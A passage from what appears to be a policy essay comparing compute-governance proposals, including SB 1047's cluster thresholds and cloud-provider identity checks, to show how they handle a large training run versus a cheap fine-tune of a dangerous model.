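At $2 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning costs $48,000. It uses less than a thousandth of the large run's compute. Suppose the resulting model can break into hospital networks.

| Proposal | Large run | Small fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Google's shared fate | Offers safer settings | Offers safer settings |
| Ramzanali's identity checks | Don't apply to an American | Don't apply to an American |
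| SB 1047's cluster duties | Apply only if the cluster is big enough | Don't apply |
| Egan and Heim | Provider checks and monitors the customer, but reports it only if it fits a risk profile | Below the threshold |
| Heim and colleagues | Provider records and verifies the run, and may wait for proof that the government knows | Below the threshold, though the provider could act on a warning |
| Microsoft's licences | Provider probably reports the run | Covered only if the threshold depends on capability and someone tests the model |
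| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Provider refuses unless the customer passes the checks | Provider logs the use but allows it |

SB 1047's result for the large run is unexpected, because the run is above 10^26 operations and costs more than $100 million. The difficulty is the definition of a cluster:

**10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips**

The provider would have had to check the customer if the 25,000 chips were part of a network of 100,000, but not if they formed a separate cluster, although the developer's duties would still have applied. A cluster of the minimum size could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, so the bill would have missed providers whose slower clusters could do the same work over a longer period. The number of chips in a minimum-size cluster would depend on the precision used to measure their speed, which the bill didn't specify.

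If both customers were foreign, Ramzanali's identity checks would cover even the $48,000 job, because they apply to jobs of any size. The checks wouldn't stop the start-up from training the model, but investigators would have a verified name after an attack on a hospital.

The proposals miss small jobs that modify an existing model mainly because they measure how much computing the customer uses, and most of the model's abilities come from the original developer's training. SB 1047 would have addressed this by requiring anyone training a covered model to explain how their tests accounted for later modifications that could help cause catastrophic harm. The original developer is able to do this work, but the requirement would have applied only if the original model was large enough for the bill to cover.

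An enforcement duty could still require the provider to cut off the start-up after a police warning, however little computing the start-up had bought. The cutoff would come too late if the start-up had already copied the model to its own computers.
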